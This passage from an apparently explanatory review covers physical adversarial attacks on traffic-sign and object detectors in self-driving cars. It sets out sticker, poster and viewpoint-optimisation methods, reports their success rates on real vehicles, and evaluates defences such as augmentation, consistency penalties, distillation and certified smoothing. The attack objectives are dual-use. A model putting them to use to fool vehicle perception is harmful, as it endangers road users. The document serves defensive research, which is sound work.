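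These attacks were optimised for a single digital image, so there was no reason to expect them to work when the view changed. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack on YOLO needlessly targeted outputs unrelated to the stop sign. They left open whether someone could build a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

### Optimising for many views

Expectation over transformation does this by putting the changes of view into the attack's objective. Let x be the image of the sign, δ the attacker's pattern and G(x + δ, d) the view of the altered sign at nuisance parameter d. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

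E[ J(G(x + δ, d), y*) ], with d drawn from a distribution p.

Here y* is the label the attacker wants, and J is a loss that is small when the classifier gives that label with high confidence. E is the average over the sampled views. The attacker draws a batch of distances, angles and brightness levels, computes the gradient of J for each, averages the gradients and adjusts δ. Repeating this with new samples favours patterns that work in many views over those that work in only one.

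Suppose a camera records 25 frames as the car approaches, five from each of five angles. Pattern A fools the classifier in 95% of frames from one angle and 10% of frames from each of the other four. Pattern B fools it in 60% of frames from every angle. An attacker who optimises for A's best angle will choose A, but one who averages over all the angles will choose B, because A's average success rate is 27% and B's is 60%. Pattern A would have the higher average only if more than about 59% of frames came from its best angle.

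Which pattern is more dangerous also depends on how the car combines frames. The table treats frames as independent, but neighbouring frames are usually alike.

| What the attack must fool | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| One frame picked at random | 27% | 60% |
| More than half of the 25 frames | 0.03% | 85% |
| All 25 frames | practically 0% | 0.0003% |
| At least one frame | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

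Averaging over views therefore defeats the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed. It helps much less when an attacker has to hide a sign in every frame, because a pattern that works well on average can still fail in its worst view. To hide the sign in half of all approaches, a pattern would have to succeed in about 97% of individual frames.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known attack of this kind comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They added two practical constraints to the averaging, and minimised

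λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y*) ].

M is a mask that is 1 where the attacker may put a sticker and 0 everywhere else, so the pattern can't spread into the background. The first term keeps the pattern small, and λ sets how strongly. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours, so the product is zero if the colour is printable.

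In the last term, each xᵢ is a different picture of the sign, and Tᵢ transforms the pattern to match it. For example, if the sign is rotated in the picture, Tᵢ rotates the pattern too. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs taken from different distances and angles, as well as synthetic changes to cropping and brightness. They point out that concurrent work by Athalye and Sutskever sampled only synthetic transformations, which can miss some physical effects.

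To decide where to put the stickers, they first optimised the pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few places. This showed which parts of the sign were most vulnerable. They then placed a mask over those parts, shaped it to look like graffiti or abstract art, and optimised the pattern again.

The team attacked two classifiers, one trained on LISA and the other on GTSRB with its German stop signs replaced by American ones. They photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). For the drive-by tests, they started filming about 250 feet away, drove at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the classifier classified the sign as the speed limit the attacker had chosen.

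| Pattern | Classifier | Chosen label | Fixed positions | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | LISA | 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA | 45 | 67% | not tested |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA | 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB | 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Both classifiers would probably still have been wrong after a majority vote. The success rates are averages, though, and the attack failed from some views between those where it succeeded. The GTSRB classifier labelled the sign "80" with 98% confidence from 15 feet straight ahead, but "stop" with 90% confidence from the same distance and 15 degrees to the side. The team tested angles of 45 and 60 degrees only at 5 feet, and tested only head-on views from 25 feet onwards.

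The setting also favoured the attacker, who knew the classifier's weights. The team cropped the signs by hand to match the images used in the optimisation. With partly random crops, the art stickers' success rate at producing the chosen label fell to 70% on the LISA classifier and 60% on the GTSRB one. The rates were 90% and 100% if any wrong label counts as a success. Eykholt and colleagues therefore answered the question Lu and colleagues raised, at least for a known classifier given well-cropped signs.

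### Choosing stable places to attack

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, used SIFT instead of averaging over views. SIFT is an older image-processing method that finds distinctive points and can recognise them again after a change of scale or rotation. Their search changes pixels near these points and needs only the classifier's confidence scores, not its weights.

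In digital tests on 1,000 dashboard-camera images, the search changed the output of a prize-winning traffic-light classifier by altering an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 values in an image. It took about 0.3 seconds per image.

Wicker and colleagues printed an altered picture of a traffic light and photographed it from several angles and distances. YOLO recognised the unaltered traffic lights but labelled the altered ones as ovens, microwaves or television screens. Wicker and colleagues present this as a refutation of Lu and colleagues. It shows that an attack can still work after some changes of view, but they give only example photographs and no success rate.

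Their explanation is also incomplete. SIFT can find the same corner of a traffic light in near and far views, which helps the attacker choose where to make changes. But this consistency is a property of SIFT, and the network under attack may respond differently to the altered corner in each view.

### When the classifier itself is invariant

If the classifier were exactly invariant to viewpoint, the attacker would not need to average over views. A sticker on a flat sign moves with the sign, so a change of viewpoint transforms both together. Let z be an image of the sign with its sticker. Exact invariance means that c(G(z, d)) = c(z) for every change of viewpoint d. So if the classifier mislabels z as "speed limit 45", it will give the same wrong label from every viewpoint.

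The same equation also implies that if the classifier reads the altered sign correctly in one view, it will do so in every view, and the attack will fail. Exact invariance makes a sticker's result the same in every frame, but it doesn't make the sticker more likely to work.

A classifier that is exactly invariant to changes in view would help an attacker who wants to hide a sign. Suppose 60% of the attacker's candidate stickers work in any given view. If the results vary independently from frame to frame, hardly any sticker will work in every one of 25 frames, but with an exactly invariant classifier, 60% will. An attacker trying to make a false sign appear would be worse off, because 25 views would no longer give 25 chances of success.

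It is not yet clear whether this happens with real classifiers. They are only approximately invariant, and mostly on images like their training images, so a classifier that labels clean signs consistently may not do so for signs with stickers. The digital tests by Crawford and colleagues are consistent with the idea, since most ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label under changes that the network had learned to tolerate. But those tests did not compare the network with a less tolerant one.

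To test directly whether a classifier's invariance to viewpoint helps an attack keep working as the car moves, researchers could train two classifiers that differ only in the range of viewpoints in their training data. They could optimise a sticker against each classifier from a single view, then measure how often it works from other views. If invariance stabilises the attack, the sticker's success rate should vary less between views on the classifier trained with the wider range.

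### Production cars

Wang and colleagues also tested the sticker attack, along with two other published methods, on four commercial car models. They optimised each attack on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs. They ran each combination three times at 5 mph, in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect.

Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of the same car. The sticker attack, optimised on Faster R-CNN, hid the sign in all three runs, and so did a second method optimised on YOLOv5. The car still recognised speed limit signs under every attack. A third method, whose original paper reported a transfer rate of about 90%, failed on all four cars.

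Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs may be a major reason for the failures. To test this memory, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it and waited for up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed. The fourth car no longer had the stop sign in memory after 20 seconds in every trial, yet none of the attacks kept it from detecting a stop sign. The car that was fooled did have a lasting memory, so the two successful patterns must have prevented detection throughout the approach. Poor transfer from the public detectors to the unknown ones in the cars is the more likely reason the other attacks failed. The low speed also made the attacks harder, since the cameras recorded more frames on the way to the sign.

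Published success rates can still overstate how well an attack works against a car with memory. An attack that fools the detector only in the far half of an approach averages a 50% success rate, but it never hides the sign from such a car. Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with memory included, and some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

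These tests measured what the car displayed to the driver, and a wrong display doesn't necessarily change how the car moves. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier work by Wang and others on complete driving systems. That work found that an attack could make a detector miss its object more than 70% of the time and still have no effect once the test included tracking, planning and control.

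Nguyen and colleagues experimented with small robot cars that lacked these intermediate stages. A network predicted a point on the road ahead, and a simple controller steered towards it. When the researchers projected false lane lines onto the track, the cars steered far off their normal course. Following a lane is a different task from reading a sign, but the result illustrates how an error can directly affect steering when the system doesn't check it against earlier frames.

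### Pictures that cars detect as signs

Appearing attacks should do better on real vehicles, because a false sign needs to fool a car that remembers signs only once. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to design a poster that people see as artwork or a logo but a detector identifies as a sign. Attackers could put the image on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt.

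One part of DiffSign's objective rewards pictures in which the detector finds the chosen sign. Another, based on CLIP, keeps out features that would make people see a real sign, such as the word "STOP". The method also crops the picture to its main object so the optimisation doesn't put the harmful pattern in the background. Ma and colleagues still average over transformations, but they report that DiffSign needs fewer rounds of this than earlier attacks.

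They printed the pictures as 60-centimetre posters and filmed them from several angles at up to 30 metres. YOLOv5 detected the intended false sign in 83.3% of frames overall.

| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, about 18,000 lux | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night, about 80 lux | 47.8% | 96.6% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that poor visibility caused the drop for the stop sign at night. But the other poster worked almost as well at night as by day, so darkness alone doesn't explain the drop. The two posters had different designs, and the detectors that recognised them were trained on different data. Ma and colleagues also argue that 47.8% of frames would be enough to fool a car with memory every time.

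When the false stop sign was transferred to other detectors, distance still mattered for YOLOv4, which detected it in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. Faster R-CNN detected it in every frame at all distances.

On two commercial cars, DiffSign succeeded in 97% of runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning after passing a poster in front of them or to one side. Wang and colleagues' 6.67% was for hiding real signs, which is harder, and DiffSign also transfers better between detectors than the older patterns. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that the cars Wang and colleagues tested have become easier to fool, and the effects of the easier task and the better transfer can't be separated using these two studies.

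In a driving simulator, the false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three versions of older attacks that also make false objects appear never did. Ma and colleagues attribute this to range. One of the older patterns worked only within about 15 metres, even against the detector it was designed for. That left too little time to affect the driving decision, so a single false detection is enough only if it happens early.

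Whether these posters are adversarial examples depends on what people see in them. Of 121 participants, 21% thought DiffSign's pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Most participants therefore disagreed with the detector. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many passers-by might notice something odd.

### Altered signs in fog and glare

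Weather also varies, and the attacker can't control it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* tested an altered stop sign in three simulated conditions, including sun glare. A virtual car approached at 30 mph, and five detectors each gave a probability that a stop sign was present. The study required an average of at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance on a dry road.

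With an unaltered sign in clear weather, the average passed 0.75 well before that point. With the altered sign, it was about 0.40 in both clear weather and glare and 0.02 in fog, so glare added nothing to the effect of the alteration at this distance. The glare setting is also odd because it placed the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which counts as night elsewhere in the study.

The clear-weather run shows the same dependence on distance that Lu and colleagues found. The average probability was about 0.65 beyond 34 metres, fell to 0.15 at about 31 metres and rose to 0.70 at about 22 metres. It then fell to 0.42 at about 16 metres and recovered at close range. A car whose software combined results from recent frames by voting, or stored a single detection, could respond quite differently to this sequence from one that used only the current frame.

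The fog result is harder to interpret because the study gives no run with an unaltered sign in the same fog. The 0.02 may be mostly due to the fog itself. The average then passed 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres, but in clear weather it became reliably high only at about 8 metres. Fog might have blurred the alteration and made the sign easier to recognise close up, but one simulated run isn't enough to show that. The simulator's weather is also simplified, and its cameras produce no motion blur.

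Bad visibility probably helps attacks that hide a real stop sign and hinders attacks that make a false sign appear. Fog can help hide a stop sign even if it also blurs the attacker's stickers. A false sign works only if the camera captures its pattern clearly, which would fit the weaker result for DiffSign's stop sign at night.

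## Representations that ignore viewpoint and light, and how they are built

Distance, shade and fog affect a classifier's answer by changing the numbers that the network computes from the image. A typical network reduces the image x to a few hundred numbers, its representation z, and then uses z to score the classes. If z stays the same when a shadow moves, so do the scores, and an attacker gains nothing by moving it.

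### Invariant, equivariant and maximally insensitive representations

Let f be the part of the network that computes z, and let G(x, d) be the image altered by a nuisance with parameter d. The representation is invariant if

f(G(x, d)) = f(x) for every d in the permitted range D.

A stop sign tilted by 10 degrees then produces exactly the same numbers as an upright one.

An equivariant representation changes in a known way that matches the change in the image:

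f(G(x, d)) = G′(f(x), d),

where G′ is a fixed operation on the representation. Robey and colleagues give the simplest version, in which G′ and G are the same operation. Suppose the representation is a map of where straight red edges occur. If a stop sign moves 8 pixels to the right, the map moves 8 pixels to the right as well. Taking the largest value anywhere in the map removes the position and leaves an invariant number, so designers often build invariance out of equivariant layers. Until that last step, the network still has information that it may need, such as the direction of an arrow.

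Achille and Soatto treat the nuisance as a random variable n and call a representation z invariant to n if the two share no mutual information, I(z;n) = 0. They also want z to be sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information the image x contains about the label y, so that I(z;y) = I(x;y). When no sufficient representation is invariant, they call a sufficient z maximally insensitive if it carries as little information about n as any sufficient representation can.

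A sufficient representation cannot always be exactly invariant to darkness. Suppose half of the photographs of "30" signs and half of the photographs of "80" signs are too dark to read. A sufficient representation then needs three values, "30", "80" and "can't tell", because merging the unreadable photographs with the readable "30" signs would lose information about the label. But "can't tell" reveals that the photograph was dark, so the best available representation is as insensitive to darkness as possible without being invariant to it.

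### Invariance from discarding information

Achille and Soatto prove that, for any nuisance n and any sufficient representation z,

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

The left side is how much the representation reveals about the nuisance, such as the scene's brightness. On the right, I(z;x) is how much information the representation keeps about the image, and I(x;y) is how much information the image contains about the label. A sufficient representation has to keep all of I(x;y), so the right side is the information it keeps but doesn't need.

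The network computes z from the image alone, so z can't contain more information about the label and the nuisance together than it does about the image, and I(z;y,n) ≤ I(z;x). The left side splits into I(z;n) + I(z;y|n), where the last term is the information z contains about the label once the nuisance is known. Because label and nuisance are independent, knowing the nuisance can't reduce this information, so I(z;y|n) is at least I(z;y), which equals I(x;y). Subtracting I(x;y) from both sides gives I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

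In a simple example, an image depends only on the sign and the light level. There are four equally common signs, which take 2 bits to tell apart, and eight equally common light levels, which take 3 bits. A representation that copies the image keeps all 5 bits, so it may reveal all 3 bits about the light. One that keeps the sign and whether the scene was dark or bright has 3 bits, and at most 1 of them can be about the light. One that keeps only the sign has 2 bits and reveals nothing about the light.

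Achille and Soatto also show that the bound is nearly tight: there is always some nuisance that comes within a small gap of it, where the gap is at most the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the image. If the image determines the label, the gap is zero. A sufficient representation is therefore invariant, or maximally insensitive where invariance is impossible, exactly when it is minimal. Minimal means that no other sufficient representation keeps less information about the image.

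This suggests a way to train for invariance without listing the nuisances. Achille and Soatto add a penalty for retained information to the usual objective and minimise

H(y|z) + β·I(z;x).

The first term is the uncertainty about the label given z, and β weights the penalty. They also show that a bottleneck between two layers has a similar effect if the later layer is still sufficient. Pooling, which merges neighbouring values, and the noise from dropout can both create such a bottleneck.

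The theorem requires the nuisance to be independent of the label and to affect z only through the image. Whether the nuisance is independent of the label depends on the data distribution. Snow, for example, is not independent of the label in a dataset where it often appears with ice warnings. If a branch hides half of such a sign, the snow is evidence about the label, so a sufficient representation has to keep information about the snow.

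Mutual information is also an average, so a tiny value doesn't rule out an attack. Suppose one entry of z changes only when a shadow crosses certain strokes of a digit, which happens in one photograph in 1,000. This adds about 0.01 bits to I(z;n), but an attacker who can place the shadow can change that entry every time. Lighting that never occurs in the distribution, such as a projected infrared pattern, doesn't affect I(z;n).

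### Random and worst-case augmentation

Random augmentation, the most common way to train for invariance, alters each training image using randomly drawn nuisance parameters and keeps its label. Worst-case augmentation, a form of adversarial training, tries several alterations of each image and trains on the one with the highest error. Both methods train the network to classify altered images correctly, but neither directly requires it to give the same output for two versions of one image.

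A consistency penalty adds that requirement. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, minimise objectives such as

loss(x′, y) + λ·KL(p(x′), p(x)).

Here x′ is the altered image, and p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ and is zero only if they are identical. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

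They tested their networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They attacked the networks with the same 775-point grid search over rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used. The table also includes a network with built-in symmetry.

| Accuracy (%) | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, grid search | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
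| Ordinary training | 95.5 | 18.9 | 92.1 | 9.5 |
| Random augmentation | 94.0 | 82.6 | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| Random augmentation with penalty | 96.2 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 73.5 |
| Worst of 10 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 71.2 |
| Worst of 10 with penalty | 96.1 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 77.5 |
| Symmetric network, ordinary training | 96.1 | 25.1 | 93.4 | 16.9 |
| Symmetric network, random augmentation | 95.1 | 84.9 | 93.1 | 71.6 |

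Random augmentation with the penalty did slightly better under the grid search than worst-of-10 training without the penalty, and it takes much less computation because it doesn't try ten versions of each image. Combining the penalty with worst-of-10 training reduced the error rate under grid search on CIFAR-10 from 28.8% to 22.5%.

These figures probably overstate the penalty's benefit a little, because Yang and colleagues chose the λ with the best accuracy under grid search on the test images. However, they report that penalised training also did better over a wide range of λ. In some experiments they also tried a finer grid of 7,500 combinations, which lowered accuracy only slightly.

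They also prove that robustness to such changes need not reduce ordinary accuracy. If data is unlimited and all altered versions of an image have the same label, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error also has the lowest ordinary error. On SVHN, where house numbers naturally appear at various angles, the penalised networks did slightly better than the ordinary one on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the two penalised networks in the table lost 1.7 and 2.8 points of ordinary accuracy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee robustness without a loss of accuracy on a finite dataset.

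### Symmetry built into the network

An ordinary convolutional layer is approximately equivariant to shifts because it applies the same filter everywhere. The symmetric network in the table, G-ResNet44, also applies each filter in mirrored form and rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. This makes the network equivariant to quarter turns and reflections, but not necessarily to the rotations used in the attack, which were at most 30 degrees. With ordinary training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under grid search was only 16.9%.

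Random augmentation raised that to 71.6%, compared with 58.3% for the ordinary network with the same augmentation, so the built-in symmetry seems to help. But an ordinary network with the consistency penalty did just as well.

Yang and colleagues also used SVHN to test two networks that include a module for estimating how an image has been transformed. Under grid search, the networks scored 13% and 37% with ordinary training, and 84% and 79% when trained with random augmentation. A network with a module designed to handle rotation can therefore still fail on most rotated images if its training data contains too few of them.

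This kind of design isn't available for cast shadows. Symmetric layers rely on a group of transformations, each of which must have an inverse, and a shadow dark enough to erase detail doesn't have one.

### Learned models of variation

For changes without a formula, such as snowfall, Robey and colleagues learn G with MUNIT, a method for translating between two sets of images. One set might be photographs of signs in clear weather and the other photographs of signs in snow, for example, but the two sets need not show the same signs. An encoder splits each image into its content and its weather, and a decoder recombines them. Keeping the content and changing the eight numbers that describe the weather produces the same scene with more or less snow.

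They then train the classifier on several random versions of each image, on the most harmful of several random draws, or on versions made harmful by gradient steps on d.

One test split GTSRB into dark and bright images. The classifier trained on labelled dark images, and G learned from unlabelled images of both kinds. Accuracy on bright test images was 40.3% with ordinary training and 64.8% with the gradient version. In a similar test with low and high contrast, random versions did best, raising accuracy from 44.5% to 69.4%, while the gradient version reached only 55.1%. Because the best method differed between the two tests, an engineer can't tell in advance which form of training will work best for a new nuisance.

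The method can also extend to conditions more severe than those in the training data. CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic sign images, grades conditions such as snow and haze from 0 to 5. Robey and colleagues learned G from levels 0 and 2 and tested the classifiers on higher levels. At level 5, the classifier trained on the most harmful of ten draws scored 70.7% in snow and 70.1% in haze, while the ordinarily trained classifier scored 60.9% and 47.5%. The ordinary classifier had an advantage because only it received labelled level-2 images.

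A model of brightness learned on GTSRB also improved classifiers trained on CURE-TSR, raising their accuracy on dark images from 47.6% to 73.0%. This could help a country that has few photographs of its own signs at night.

All of these tests used fixed images and did not search for the worst value of d at test time, so the results measure average accuracy under new conditions and don't show how well the classifiers would withstand an attacker. These averages are far below the 99% that good classifiers reach on the ordinary GTSRB test set. The brightness model also learns from differences between whole images, so its training does not specifically encourage it to produce a sharp shadow across part of a sign.

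### Training on harmful 3D viewpoints

VIAT, the method in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, renders each training object from new camera positions with a neural radiance field, as ViewFool does.

For each object, a search finds a distribution of viewpoints at which the network does badly. ViewFool used a single bell curve, which can cover only one region of harmful views. VIAT uses a mixture of 15 curves, since an object often has several such regions. The network then trains on views drawn from these distributions together with ordinary photographs.

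Repeating the full search after every change to the network would take too long, so VIAT updates the distribution for only one object per class in each pass through the data. It also sometimes trains on one object using views found for another of the same class, because views harmful for one sofa are usually harmful for others.

The team made 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes, trained on nine objects from each class and tested on the tenth. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs and on harmful views found by VIAT's own search.

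| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, harmful views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, harmful views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
| Added common views | 85.8 | 19.3 | 92.8 | 46.5 |
| Added random views | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| VIAT | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

VIAT did much better than training on random views, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. It also remained effective against ViewFool's search, under which ResNet-50 scored 59.8%. But these figures are averages over distributions of harmful views. An attacker who chose the single worst view of each object could lower accuracy further.

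The gains on real images were much smaller. On video frames of real objects, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.9% for cameras but only from 38.8% to 39.8% for chairs and from 76.3% to 76.7% for shoes. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and poses, it rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. There was less to gain because these images don't come from a search for harmful views, but training on synthetic objects may also carry over poorly to real ones.

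On ImageNet-V+, the large set of harmful views, ViT-B/16 scored 75.5% after VIAT, while the best of the 40 networks trained in other ways scored 29.4%. That comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the 1,000 synthetic objects in ImageNet-V+, which span 100 classes, are apparently the same collection that VIAT drew its training objects from. If so, ViT-B/16 had already trained on most of them.

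### Sign descriptions as a training signal

LAMDA needs no altered images. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) developed it in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* after finding that vision-language models performed well on attacked signs. Those models are too large to run in real time in a car, so LAMDA transfers some of their knowledge to a small classifier, a process called distillation.

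A vision-language model first describes training images of each sign, including shape, colours, border and symbols. The text encoder of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, turns the descriptions into a list of numbers for each class, and does the same for the class names. Both sets of numbers then stay fixed.

During training, a small extra network maps the classifier's representation into the same space as the text. One added term in the objective pulls the mapped representation towards the description of the correct class and away from the others. A second term uses the similarity between class names, so that "speed limit 50" counts as closer to "speed limit 80" than to "no entry". After training, the classifier runs without the text or the extra network, so it is as fast as before.

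The table gives accuracy with ordinary training and then with LAMDA, calculated from the reported gains. Swin-T is a type of vision transformer. The attacks use light spots (Hsiao and colleagues), shadows (Zhong and colleagues), and stickers (Eykholt and colleagues).

| Dataset and network | Clean (%) | Light (%) | Shadow (%) | Stickers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 96.0 → 99.99 | 75.8 → 79.4 | 61.4 → 73.9 | 50.4 → 54.8 |
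| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 96.1 → 99.99 | 73.8 → 76.1 | 56.7 → 65.9 | 55.3 → 60.4 |
| GTSRB, Swin-T | 99.5 → 99.99 | 75.6 → 76.6 | 71.1 → 74.4 | 66.9 → 69.1 |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 99.0 → 99.99 | 71.1 → 75.4 | 68.1 → 76.3 | 58.9 → 60.8 |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 99.3 → 99.1 | 48.4 → 50.9 | 61.6 → 66.3 | 51.5 → 55.1 |
| LISA, ResNet-34 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 42.3 → 55.5 | 58.4 → 64.8 | 56.8 → 64.6 |
| LISA, Swin-T | 98.7 → 99.6 | 40.8 → 52.1 | 60.5 → 65.1 | 53.0 → 55.1 |
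| LISA, ViT-B/16 | 98.9 → 99.8 | 43.3 → 44.7 | 60.2 → 70.3 | 43.6 → 46.5 |

LAMDA improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of attack, network and dataset. Each of the nine other defences in the study, such as dropout and image compression, lowered accuracy in at least one combination. The gains were modest: even with LAMDA, the networks misclassified about half of the LISA images with light spots.

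The clean GTSRB results look odd. All four networks reach 99.99% accuracy from quite different starting points, which would mean about one error each on the standard test set of 12,630 images. Someone should reproduce this result before relying on it.

A larger limitation is that the attacks were not adapted to each defence. MohajerAnsari and colleagues generated the attacked images in advance against two fixed networks, one for each dataset, and used the same images to test every defence. This makes the attack much weaker. With ordinary training, their GTSRB networks classified 57% to 71% of the shaded images correctly, whereas Zhong and colleagues' search fooled its target GTSRB network on about 90% of images. A real attacker with access to a LAMDA classifier's scores could search for shadows that fool that classifier. MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave attacks with direct access to the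 network for future work. They also excluded adversarial training because they compared only methods that train on clean data.

One control suggests that the content of the text matters. With the sign descriptions and names, ResNet-18's accuracy on shaded GTSRB images was 12.5 points higher than with ordinary training, but with irrelevant text in their place it was 6.4 points lower.

They also put two printed bars on a real "speed limit 35" sign and photographed it from four distances between 0.8 and 4.6 metres. Across four networks, 6 of 16 predictions were correct with ordinary training and 12 of 16 with LAMDA. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the test used only one sign and four distances.

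### Certified ranges of rotation and brightness

A stronger search could lower the accuracy of any of these defences. A certificate rules this out for a defined range of changes. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) obtains certificates by smoothing, in which the classifier labels many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the class with the highest average probability.

For brightness, the copies receive random shifts from a bell curve with standard deviation τ. Let p₁ be the average probability of the leading class and p₂ that of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every brightness shift b that satisfies

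|b| < (τ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

with Φ⁻¹ as in the half-space formula. For example, if τ is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, the certificate covers every shift up to about 0.26, or 65 grey levels.

The formula works because brightness shifts add up. If an attacker brightens the image by b, the random copies are still drawn from the same brightness levels, but the bell curve that sets how likely each level is becomes centred on b. When b is small, the old and new curves largely overlap, so the average probabilities can change only by a limited amount for any network.

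Each rotation resamples the image on the pixel grid, so two turns of 15 degrees give a slightly different result from one turn of 30. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and smooth each version with pixel noise. This gives an L2 distance R around each version within which the classifier's answer can't change. They then prove that the image at any angle in between is closer than R to one of the versions they checked.

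The table gives Li and colleagues' results for 500 ImageNet photographs. The first column is the share that the smoothed network classifies correctly with a certificate for the whole range. The other two columns give accuracy under the attacks they tried.

| Change | Certified (%) | Smoothed network, attacked (%) | Ordinary network, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
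| Brightness and contrast, each ±40% | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

For brightness, certification sacrifices little accuracy, since the ordinary network scored 74.4% on unaltered images. For scaling, the ordinary network withstood the attacks better than the smoothed one did, so the guarantee came with lower measured accuracy. Rotation results were better on CIFAR-10, with 63.6% certified for ±30 degrees.

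The certificates are statistical because Li and colleagues estimate the probabilities from samples. They accept a 0.1% chance of error and use up to 100,000 altered copies per image for changes such as brightness. This sampling is practical for testing a classifier in advance, but hardly practical for every frame in a moving car.

A certificate covers only the image changes that its formula describes. The brightness formula adds the same amount to every pixel value with no upper limit, but a camera caps values at 255. A brightness certificate therefore doesn't cover an over-exposed sign whose details have merged into white.

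A shadow darkens only part of the sign, so no setting of rotation or uniform brightness can produce it. Some of Li and colleagues' certificates also cover any further pixel change with an L2 norm of up to 0.05. A shadow that lowers values from 0.6 to 0.26 over a quarter of a 48 by 48 crop has an L2 norm of about 14, nearly 300 times that limit.

Smoothing could in principle cover shadows too, given a formula for them. Li and colleagues note that their method for rotation applies to any change in which pixel values vary continuously with the parameters, or with a finite number of jumps. But a triangular shadow has six coordinates, so trying just 20 values of each would mean checking 64 million versions of every image, each with its own noisy copies.

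### Progress on viewpoint and on cast light

Changes in viewpoint are easier to handle for signs than for vehicles, because projective maps of one photograph can approximate other views of a flat sign. The consistency penalty that worked for rotations and shifts should extend to these maps, although Yang and colleagues didn't test them. Approximating other views of buses and lorries requires 3D models or many photographs of each object, and VIAT's large gains on renderings have so far carried over only weakly to real images.

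Cast light is easy to imitate roughly, but robustness to it has had fewer strong tests. Robey and colleagues' brightness models and Li and colleagues' certificates cover lighting changes that affect the whole image. LAMDA was tested on shadows and light spots, but only fixed ones. The most direct evidence still comes from the teams that designed the attacks and repeated the search after retraining the classifiers. The shadow search still succeeded on most images, and the light-spot search succeeded on a minority.

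The consistency penalty needs only two versions of the same image, so trying it on shadows would take little extra work. On CIFAR-10, it raised worst-case accuracy under rotations and shifts from 58% to 73% without searching for the worst rotations and shifts during training. Researchers could add the penalty to training with Zhong and colleagues' random shadows, then run the shadow search again on the retrained classifier.

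## Whether such invariance protects against pixel perturbations and patches

A classifier that was correct at every tilt and under every shadow would, by definition, resist natural-variation attacks. The gradient calculation suggested that it would still be vulnerable to pixel perturbations, because making a classifier ignore one nuisance removes only one of the gradient's thousands of directions. It might resist them if both kinds of attack exploited one general oversensitivity, and several teams have tested trained networks to find out.

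### Networks trained against one kind of attack

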